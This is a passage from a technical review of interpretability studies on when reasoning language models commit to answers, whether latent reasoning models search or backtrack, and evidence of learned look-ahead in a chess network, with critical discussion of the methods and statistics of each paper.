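The first method was a probe that pools the activations of all the tokens so far and learns how much to weight each one. Probes that used a single token did little better than chance. The second method stopped the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and either named the answer the model had settled on or replied that it couldn't yet tell.

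On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For R1, the probe's rate of improvement differed from Gemini's by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

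Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing without disclosing an answer that can already be decoded with high confidence. In one MMLU-Redux response about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 percent confident from the start. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

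A probe can assign high confidence to an answer that the model later changes. In a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in one answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38, R1's reasoning turned to a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

The amount of reasoning needed also depends on the model. For the 1.5B distill of R1, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall from memory.

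Backtracking and similar changes of direction were less common in responses where the probe was confident throughout. R1 averaged 0.020 per step in these responses and 0.045 in the others. This is only about a twofold difference, although the paper's abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. Depending on the model and data set, the written changes of direction tended to follow shifts in the probe, precede them, or show no clear relation to them in time.

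Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct, rather than which answer the model will give. They used QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and split each chain of thought into segments, each ending in an answer. Most probes scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance, and the probe for the 32B distilled model scored above 0.9 on AIME problems. The probes did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, than on the 8B distilled model.

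The probes could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. For the 8B distill on mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 65 percent a tenth of the way through a stretch to 79 percent at the end. Always guessing "correct" would have scored about 77 percent, because that share of the model's intermediate answers was correct. The probe's score for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones is better evidence, and it also rose towards the end of the stretch, where it reached 0.84.

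Part of this signal may reflect the difficulty of the problem, but it was still useful for deciding when to stop. When the researchers ended the reasoning at the first answer to which the probe gave at least an 85 percent chance of being correct, the 8B distill used 24 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. Without early stopping, the model kept checking after this information was available, much as models do when they propose the same answer several times.

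### The next name or the final answer

A chain of thought that compares several options has to name them. Just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain information about that name. If the name is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer can succeed even though the model hasn't decided anything. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed a test that separates information about the upcoming name from evidence of a decision.

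They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and asked for an explanation before the answer. The built-in thinking mode was off. In each correct response, they found the first mention of a wrong candidate and took the activation one token earlier, provided that the model had not yet named the right answer. They then trained two probes of the same kind on these activations. One predicted the name about to appear, $M$, and the other predicted the final answer, $F$. The researchers compared them with

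$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left(\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right]\right) - \left(\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{K}\right]\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is a probe's accuracy, $K$ is the number of candidates, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over puzzles. Each bracket subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing. Guessing is easier for $M$ because it is always a wrong candidate, which leaves only $K-1$ possibilities.

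| Model | Next name (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 points |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was at chance 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39 percent four tokens before, and 86 percent one token before.

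To check whether the probe was too weak to find an early decision, Han and colleagues added a vector for the right answer to the activations. Adding it at a tenth of full strength raised Qwen3.5-4B's score for the final answer from 22.1 to 31.7 percent. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this type, but the model might encode its decision in another form.

In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another name in the same response. The model wrote the other name 70 percent of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without the replacement. This shows that a model can name a different candidate without changing its final answer, though the effect on the name itself is unsurprising because the replaced activation came just before it.

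The researchers also found a clear counterexample in Qwen3-8B, which they tested on ordinary MMLU questions with thinking mode on. Their probe, like the one used by Boppana and colleagues, pools activations from all the text so far. At positions where the next option letter in the text was not the final answer, the layer 22 probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points, while the probe for the next letter beat its own by 23.0. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option, by a margin of 40.2 points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one.

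The reason for the reversal is unclear because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed between the two experiments. An attempt to vary the model and task separately failed when the probes for the next name did not train reliably on the puzzles. One likely factor is that Qwen3-8B could answer many MMLU questions from memory, whereas Qwen3.5-4B had to work through the puzzles.

The critique therefore applies most strongly to probes placed just before a candidate's name. It does not explain the early answers in *Reasoning Theater* well, because the counterexample used a similar probe on similar questions. It also barely applies to the tool-use probe, which reads the activations before the model starts discussing its options.

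### When the answer stops changing

An experiment can test for commitment by cutting off the reasoning and seeing which answer the model gives. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence of a chain of thought. They added the marker that ends the reasoning and the beginning of a final answer, then recorded the model's most likely answer and its confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

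$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

They also sorted the sentences into stages by the model's confidence: no guess, a passing guess that the model would later abandon, and the final answer. The last two stages were those where confidence was above the halfway point between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full chain.

The tests covered GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science problems. Confidence usually jumped instead of rising gradually. In GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68 percent.

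The models often changed their answers before the boundary. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS chains that went through other guesses first averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Different attempts at the same problem tended to go through the same guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were therefore trying candidate answers one after another, although the experiment doesn't show how they chose between them.

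The way the researchers selected chains probably makes the pattern look cleaner than it is. They kept only chains in which the model couldn't answer correctly without reasoning and reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This guaranteed a large overall rise, though the rise could still have been gradual.

The boundary can also be identified only in hindsight. In the problem about the number of bits in 66666, the 14B distill wrote that the answer was 20 before it changed method and found 19. If the researchers had cut off the reasoning there, the model would probably have answered 20 with some confidence, and only the later text shows that 20 was a passing guess. Forcing an answer may also make a model settle on one it would otherwise have kept checking.

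Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the stages from the activations, so they could stop the reasoning once the answer had settled. The largest median saving was 55 percent of the tokens, for Gemma on MATH-500. But on those chains, the probe missed the boundary completely 25 percent of the time and stopped too early 16 percent of the time.

Stopping GPT-OSS at the probe's first signal on the same problems saved 39 percent of the tokens and kept 89 percent of the normal accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 percent of the tokens and kept 98 percent of the accuracy. The probe transferred less well to ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where it saved only 6 percent of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent.

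Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, defined commitment without a probe. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and asked for a five-line response with the verdict at the end. At each token $t$ before the verdict, they calculated the model's preference directly from its output probabilities:

$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no})$$

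$P_t$ is the probability that the model would continue with one of the phrases that express that answer. The model counted as committed from the first token at which $\delta_t$ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88 percent confidence) and after which $\delta_t$ never favoured the other answer before the verdict.

This happened on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. In the hardest version of the task, the model was right 84 percent of the time, but its preference just before the verdict always matched the answer it gave. The measure therefore tracks the model's choice rather than the correct answer. The lead depends on the response format and was shorter with stricter templates. In a small steering test, the researchers could shift $\delta_t$ slightly but rarely changed the answer.

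### Text that no longer affects the answer

If a model has committed to an answer, changing the text that follows should have little effect on that answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this by randomly changing numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The model kept its original answer 61 percent of the time when they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, and 95 percent of the time when they changed the same share after it.

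This comparison favours the later text because the model could still attend to the intact calculation when that text was altered. In the test of the earlier text, the researchers deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had only the altered version to work from. When they altered half the later numbers, the answer still changed 28 percent of the time. Text after the boundary therefore seldom improves the answer, but errors in it can make the answer wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that this text may have effects their test doesn't measure, such as helping with a follow-up question.

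Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this kind of text across nine models and seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer after each step, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatches their detectors flagged, 58 percent were steps where the probability hardly moved. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had settled on its answer.

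Their test for a stated answer is crude because it only checks whether the answer has appeared somewhere in the text. A model that mentions the right option while comparing it with others would count as having reached it, so some of the mismatches may involve no early commitment.

A better test replaced the text of these steps with text from elsewhere. This changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. The finding isn't specific to reasoning models, since several of the nine models had no reasoning training.

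The researchers also tried to show that the early signal influences the answer. They removed the direction $\hat{d}$ that the output layer associates with the answer token from the activation $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 38 percent for the 7B distill of R1 and 55 percent for the 32B distill. These are the strongest results across several layers and benchmarks, and the last comes from a test with only 20 problems. For each test, Li and colleagues also reported the value of $\alpha$, from 1 to 10, that most affected the answer's probability. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction, while $\alpha = 10$ reverses it and makes it nine times as strong. Because the direction also directly raises the answer token's score, weakening it could stop the model from writing the answer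 without affecting any earlier decision.

### How far ahead the model plans

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models have a plan for the reasoning itself. The researchers trained small adapters, called Tele-Lens, that take the activation at a single token and predict the following tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the study's 12 tasks.

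In one task, Parity, the model has to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and it counts through the sequence in its chain of thought. With one digit left to check, the adapter gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. If either model had worked out the answer internally before it started counting, the adapter should have had a chance to detect it much earlier.

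Early signals did appear on tests of general knowledge, as they did in *Reasoning Theater*. However, the answers read from the first few reasoning tokens were less accurate than those the model gave without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that these signals reflect a rough impression of the answer rather than a completed line of reasoning. The adapter's limits could also lower its accuracy, especially since Boppana and colleagues found that probes worked much better when they combined many tokens. On Parity, though, the limited depth of a forward pass is an independent reason to expect that the model has to count in writing.

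Predicting the length of the reasoning is a more direct test of planning. If a model plans its steps at the start, it should be possible to predict from its first activations roughly how long the reasoning will be. These predictions were unreliable on most tasks. Parity and Subsum, where the model has to find the largest sum that can be made from part of a list of numbers, were exceptions.

On both of these tasks, longer inputs require longer reasoning, so the adapter can predict the length of the reasoning from how many digits or numbers the prompt contains, even if the model has planned nothing. The researchers compared this with a task called Cycle, in which the input lists connections that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model has to decide whether two points are on the same loop. The model follows the connections from one point, so the length of its reasoning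 depends on the distance between the points, not on the length of the list. The adapter could not predict the length of the reasoning well on this task.

Dong and colleagues found that probes can predict a response's length and number of steps from the prompt, but the same shortcut could affect this result. Even if a probe couldn't predict the length, the model might still have a plan. It might have chosen a method without representing how many steps it would take.

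Predictions of the next few tokens also became less accurate with distance. In the specially trained model, the adapter's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two positions. At later positions, accuracy stayed higher on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Regular text is predictable whether or not the model has a plan, as when a model counts in twos.

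Causal evidence that reasoning models plan their steps would have to resemble the evidence from rhymes. Researchers would need to change an early representation of the answer, leave the later activations alone, and find that the model then writes different steps that lead to the new answer. Steering tool calls comes closest, because the model's written reasons changed along with its decision. But the steering vector remained active while the model wrote those reasons, so it could have biased each sentence separately, without any plan.

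## Search in models that reason without words

Latent reasoning models carry out intermediate steps in hidden vectors, so they don't have to reduce each step to a token. A single vector might represent several possible next steps and let the model explore them in parallel. Researchers have reported parallel search in one type of latent reasoning model and backtracking in another. In both cases, a simpler process could explain much of the evidence.

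### Feeding a vector back into the model

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known design, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In latent mode, the model uses its last hidden state, called a continuous thought, as the next input instead of picking a token. After a set number of these thoughts, it returns to text and writes its answer.

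The researchers trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in stages. It first learned from written step-by-step solutions. At each later stage, the researchers replaced one more written step, starting with the first, with continuous thoughts, and scored the model only on the remaining text. The training therefore favoured thoughts that helped the model predict the rest of the solution, without specifying what those thoughts should contain.

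The main test of search in Coconut was ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might include "Tom is a bompus", "Every bompus is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a zhorpus" among many irrelevant statements, and ask which of two categories Tom belongs to. The statements form a graph with an arrow from each item to its category, and the right answer is the category that a path of arrows connects to Tom. Coconut answered 97.0 percent of the puzzles correctly. GPT-2 scored 77.5 percent when trained to reason in writing and 76.7 percent when trained to answer immediately.

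Hao and colleagues examined what the thoughts contained by ending the latent mode early, making the model write the remaining steps, and measuring the probability of each category it might name next. In a puzzle about Alex, who belonged directly to four categories, "lempus" had the highest probability after one thought, at 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus" had the highest, at 0.87, although it was reached through "grimpus", not "lempus". A greedy search would have continued from "lempus". The researchers concluded that Coconut performs something like a breadth-first search, which explores everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on.

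### Several nodes in one vector

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) worked out how a transformer could search without reasoning in words. Suppose a model is given a graph with the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and is asked whether A leads to E or to G. A model that reasons in words has to choose between B and C. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

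Suppose instead that each node $v$ has a vector $u_v$ of length 1, and that all these vectors are perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can produce the thoughts

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start. In the example, this gives

$$t_0 = u_A, \qquad t_1 = \frac{u_A + u_B + u_C}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E}{\sqrt{5}}.$$

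The dot product of $t_2$ with $u_E$ is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, and with $u_G$ it is 0. The model can therefore answer E after two thoughts without choosing between B and C.

The first layer copies the start and end of each arrow to a single position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow whose start it contains and adds the node at its end. Since $t_1$ contains both B and C, the model follows B→D and C→E in the same pass. It never follows F→G, because F never enters the thought vector. An MLP then removes small stray components and equalises the weights of the remaining nodes.

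The number of thoughts this requires grows with the longest distance between two nodes in the graph. When a transformer of fixed depth reasons in written tokens instead, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes, although nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

This procedure is a breadth-first search, but it evaluates very little. It follows every branch equally and compares the two possible answers only at the end.

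Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them, and its internal activity broadly matched the theory. At the first step, the second layer gave arrows it could follow an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the others. But the model weighted nodes unequally, giving newly reached nodes more weight than older ones and nodes on the correct path the most. This might be a form of evaluation, but the model had been trained on the correct node at every stage. A version trained on randomly chosen nodes at the right distance explored the graph in a similar way.

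### Solving ProsQA without the thoughts

The original Coconut paper already gave reason to doubt that the thoughts were doing the search. Hao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with the same stages but removed the written steps without adding thoughts. This model scored 95.5 percent on ProsQA, only 1.5 points below Coconut. With a fixed filler token in place of each thought, it scored 96.6 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training stages. The researchers acknowledged that computing capacity might not be the limiting factor on this task.

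Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this more directly in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reason in six latent thoughts, using either Coconut or CODI, a related method that trains a model's hidden states to match those it has when it reasons in writing. They then cut the latent reasoning short. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models rarely needed any thoughts to reach the same answer they gave with all six. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps.

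A second experiment used models trained to answer immediately, reason in writing or use latent thoughts, with the same training data for all three modes. On ProsQA, the Coconut models did equally well with and without latent thoughts, and the CODI models' scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also reinterpret the original evidence. They found that the most probable category after the first thought was usually the model's final answer, so the model seems to settle on an answer at once. Hao and colleagues obtained their probabilities by making the model continue with written steps, which its training stages had taught it to do. Those probabilities can look like a search tree even if the model doesn't need the tree to answer.

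Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the models might still search while processing the prompt, or might use their thoughts to search when those thoughts aren't cut off. But if removing the thoughts doesn't change the answer, the models' success on ProsQA isn't evidence that the thoughts carry out a search.

### Training from scratch

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) reached the same conclusion about fine-tuned models at about the same time, but a different one about models trained from scratch. The table shows accuracy on ProsQA, using a simplified version of the puzzles for the models trained from scratch.

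| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

In fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer had the highest probability from the first thought onwards. The researchers infer that the model finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it from thought to thought. In the models trained from scratch, the correct next node usually had the highest probability, but its neighbours kept substantial probability, as the theory of parallel search predicts.

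The very low scores without thoughts probably exaggerate how much these models depend on search. Guessing between the two options would give 50 percent, so a model that scores 13.8 percent must often name something other than those options. A likely reason is that training taught the model to name the nth node on the path after n thoughts. With no thoughts, it may name a node near the start instead of answering the question.

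The same training could explain why the model spreads probability over several neighbours. A model that has to predict the next node before it has determined the right path would give some probability to each candidate, as any language model does when several next words are plausible. Zhu and colleagues' attention measurements are better evidence of search because they show the model following several arrows from the nodes it has reached.

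*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) adds a causal test. The researchers took pairs of eight-step problems that differed in their connections at one depth. They moved the latent state at a given step from one problem to the other and let the model recompute the later states. If a model explores one level per step, a difference at the fifth level should start to matter only around the fifth state. The Bottleneck-latent design clearly showed this kind of pattern, and the researchers suggest it may perform a "soft" forward search. The pattern was less clear in the other latent design they tested.

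A model trained from scratch won't necessarily use its thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also compared models with about 15 million parameters each, some deeper and narrower than others. The two-layer model, with vectors of 768 numbers, averaged 96.0 percent with thoughts and 30.9 percent without. A 12-layer model, with vectors of 320 numbers, averaged 72.4 percent with thoughts and 70.0 percent without. Width seems to matter more than depth, perhaps because wider vectors have more room for separate nodes.

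Pretraining may also work against this kind of search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, a small open language model, equal mixtures of several token vectors. Each mixture collapsed towards a single prediction in the model's last layers. This tendency was absent at the start of pretraining and grew as training continued. That is consistent with next-token training, which trains a model to favour a single next token.

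They found something similar in QwQ-32B, an ordinary reasoning model, using a method called Soft Thinking, which feeds back an average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. The model's activations were almost the same as when it received only the most probable token, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. But most of the mixtures were close to a single token, so there was usually little for the model to explore. Many of the alternatives were also trivial, such as two kinds of bracket, rather than different methods of solving a problem.

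### Thoughts that affect the answer

Continuous thoughts contribute more on arithmetic. Coconut scored 34.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, compared with 21.6 percent when Hao and colleagues used the same training stages without continuous thoughts. A model that wrote out its reasoning scored 42.9 percent.

These thoughts look more like a calculation than a search. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the unembedding matrix to Coconut's thoughts, they found 30, then 40, then 70 ranked highest. Counting numbers from the question as available for any step, they could find a complete correct solution in 65 to 93 percent of the problems a model answered correctly, depending on the model. Solutions to other problems appeared in at most 8 percent of cases.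 These results are evidence of what the thoughts encode, but they don't prove that the model uses every step.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one of six thoughts with a vector of zeros and let Coconut and CODI models of up to 4B parameters continue. In several models, this changed 10 to 20 percent or more of the answers on GSM8K, while the rate on common-sense questions was mostly below 10 percent. The effect depended on which thought they removed and was often largest for those in the middle of the sequence. A vector of zeros is an unnatural input, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

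Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affected what they could read from later ones. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next. In latent reasoning, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently ran from an early thought straight to the last. This pattern doesn't fit a strict level-by-level search well, because such a search would pass information through every level. But they didn't test graph problems, where that kind of search would be most useful.

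A test for competing answers gave different results depending on how the model's thoughts were read. The test used yes-or-no questions to which the model gave both answers over repeated runs. When "yes" and "no" were scored as continuations of a fixed answer template, one of them dominated from the early thoughts onwards. When the same thoughts were read with a separate probing prompt, both answers kept considerable support until the last step. The thoughts may therefore contain information about an alternative answer that no longer has much influence on the output.

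The results in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) suggest that latent thoughts play a modest role, although the paper describes early ones as causally critical. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7 percent of answers. Replacing a problem's thoughts with those from another problem changed 2.5 percent, whereas replacing a written chain of thought changed 95 percent.

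### Backtracking in a model that repeats its layers

Recurrent-depth models use a different design. They run some of their layers many times before producing each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two layers, the prelude $P$, convert the text $x$ into vectors $e$. A block of four layers, $R$, then runs $r$ times, and two final layers, the coda $C$, produce the next-token probabilities $p$:

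$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The initial hidden state $s_0$ is random noise, and the block receives $e$ in every loop. During training, Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops, with an average of 32.

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) used this property to track how Huginn's answer developed. They passed the state after each loop through the coda to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. This readout is more direct than the logit lens, but training seldom used fewer than ten loops, so the earliest readouts may be less reliable.

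They wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some tested facts, definitions, logic or arithmetic, and others were deliberately misleading. They ran Huginn on each question with the options in 25 different orders, for 30 loops each time. In one question, Huginn was told that starfish aren't fish, despite their name, and had to choose what they are. Its probabilities for the four options were roughly equal at first. "Fish" then took the lead, and "echinoderm", the correct answer, later overtook it.

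Cui and Ye count a backtracking event when one answer has the highest probability for at least three loops in a row, and a different answer later does so for at least three in a row and becomes the final answer. They found such events in 32 percent of instances, and these instances had 34 percent higher accuracy than the rest. In 72 percent of the events, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52 percent it moved to the correct answer.

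The probabilities also kept changing for 54 percent longer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. The paper's abstract gives this as a 54 percent reduction with unrelated options, but the reduction works out to about 35 percent. When the researchers removed the correct option, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 loops.

### Search or gradual settling

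Cui and Ye interpret these patterns as search, in which the model commits to a superficial match and then corrects itself. But the leading answer can change even if the model never examines or rejects a candidate. Suppose the score of "echinoderm" minus the score of "fish" after loop $i$ is

$$d_i = 1 - 3 \times 0.8^i.$$

Each loop moves this difference a fifth of the remaining distance towards 1. The difference is negative for the first four loops, when "fish" leads, and positive from the fifth loop onwards, when "echinoderm" leads. This switch would count as a backtracking event, although the process does the same thing in every loop. Such a switch would only require word associations to affect the state sooner than more specific knowledge does.

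Settling could explain the other patterns too. If the options have similar final scores, their probabilities will take longer to separate, and if no option fits, the probabilities may never separate clearly. The even spread at the start might reflect the random initial state, before the question has had much effect on it.

Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each repeated layer converges to its own fixed point, a state that further loops don't change. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that Huginn's states also approach fixed points. A search could also end at a fixed point, so convergence alone doesn't show whether these models search.

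*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Huginn, found little sign of separate reasoning steps. Lu and colleagues gave the model problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and made it answer immediately. The intermediate result, 6, and the answer, 7, both rose quickly in the first few loops, whereas 6 should have become prominent first if the model worked step by step. Around the sixth loop, the two briefly swapped ranks in most examples, which the researchers suggest might mean that the model was re-evaluating the answer. The readout depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method, but the combination that Cui and Ye used, the end of the block read through the coda, did produce sensible numbers.

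The higher accuracy after backtracking doesn't establish that backtracking helps, because Cui and Ye compared different instances, and those with a change of leader may have involved different kinds of question. The size of the difference is also unclear. An event ends with the model's final answer, so accuracy in instances with a change of leader should be about 52 percent. If the advantage were 34 percentage points, the other instances would score about 18 percent, which is worse than guessing. A relative difference of 34 percent seems more likely, and would put them at about 39 percent.

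The breakdown of abandoned answers also includes no cases in which the model abandoned the correct answer, since the three wrong options account for 72, 22 and 6 percent. Either this never happened or the breakdown omits it. If it was omitted, the figures can't show how often backtracking does harm, and the chance rate for the most similar wrong option would be a third, not the 25 percent that Cui and Ye use. The observed 72 percent is well above both rates.

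Stopping the model earlier would have produced the answer it later abandoned, so in one sense the later loops cause the change, but this would be true whether the model was searching or settling. A better test would change the state partway through so that a different wrong answer leads, and then let the model continue. Geiping and colleagues chose the random start and the repeated input partly to encourage the model to reach the same final state wherever it begins. If Huginn still reached the same answer by a similar path, the wrong answer that originally led would have had no role in finding it. If the model does search, researchers should also be able to find components that evaluate the candidates, as they have tried to in networks that play chess and Sokoban.

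## Chess and Sokoban networks with traced planning

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from networks that play chess and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Unlike reasoning language models, these networks take in a board and output a move without producing a chain of thought. They are easier to study because the rules of the game define exactly what a future move is and each square of the board has its own place in the network's activations. Researchers therefore know what a plan would look like and where to look for it, which makes these networks a useful standard for judging the evidence from language models.

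### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network picks a move in a single forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens, except that every square can attend to every other. It learned by imitating the results of searches, so training rewarded it for anticipating what a search would find.

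The researchers tested for look-ahead, which is less demanding than search. In *38.3*, a podcast interview with Filan (2024), Jenner described look-ahead as representing specific moves the network is likely to make later and using them to choose the current move. Many chess positions don't require this, so the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not.

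In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move looks bad unless the player has seen the rook move that follows. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should influence its choice of the knight move before the rook has moved.

Activation patching supports this. The researchers made a small change to each board that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied the activation at one square from the changed board into a run on the original. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the first move's target and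 the altered square.

Leela's attention heads provide a second line of evidence. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this single attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 percent of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. Leela seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

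Third, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move. Given the target square of the first move, $t_1$, it scores every square $y$ as the possible target of the third, $t_3$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left((U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1}) + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe predicted the move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

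Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the probe's direction often harmed Leela's play, but so did random changes of similar size, and the team had not shown that adding a probe vector could make Leela choose a different specific move. The patching and attention experiments provide stronger evidence because their interventions change the output in ways that depend on the future move, although some puzzles showed no effect.

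The experiments also don't show which algorithm Leela uses. It might start from an attractive checkmate and work back to a move that prepares it, or it might consider each available move and follow it forward. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares lines.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

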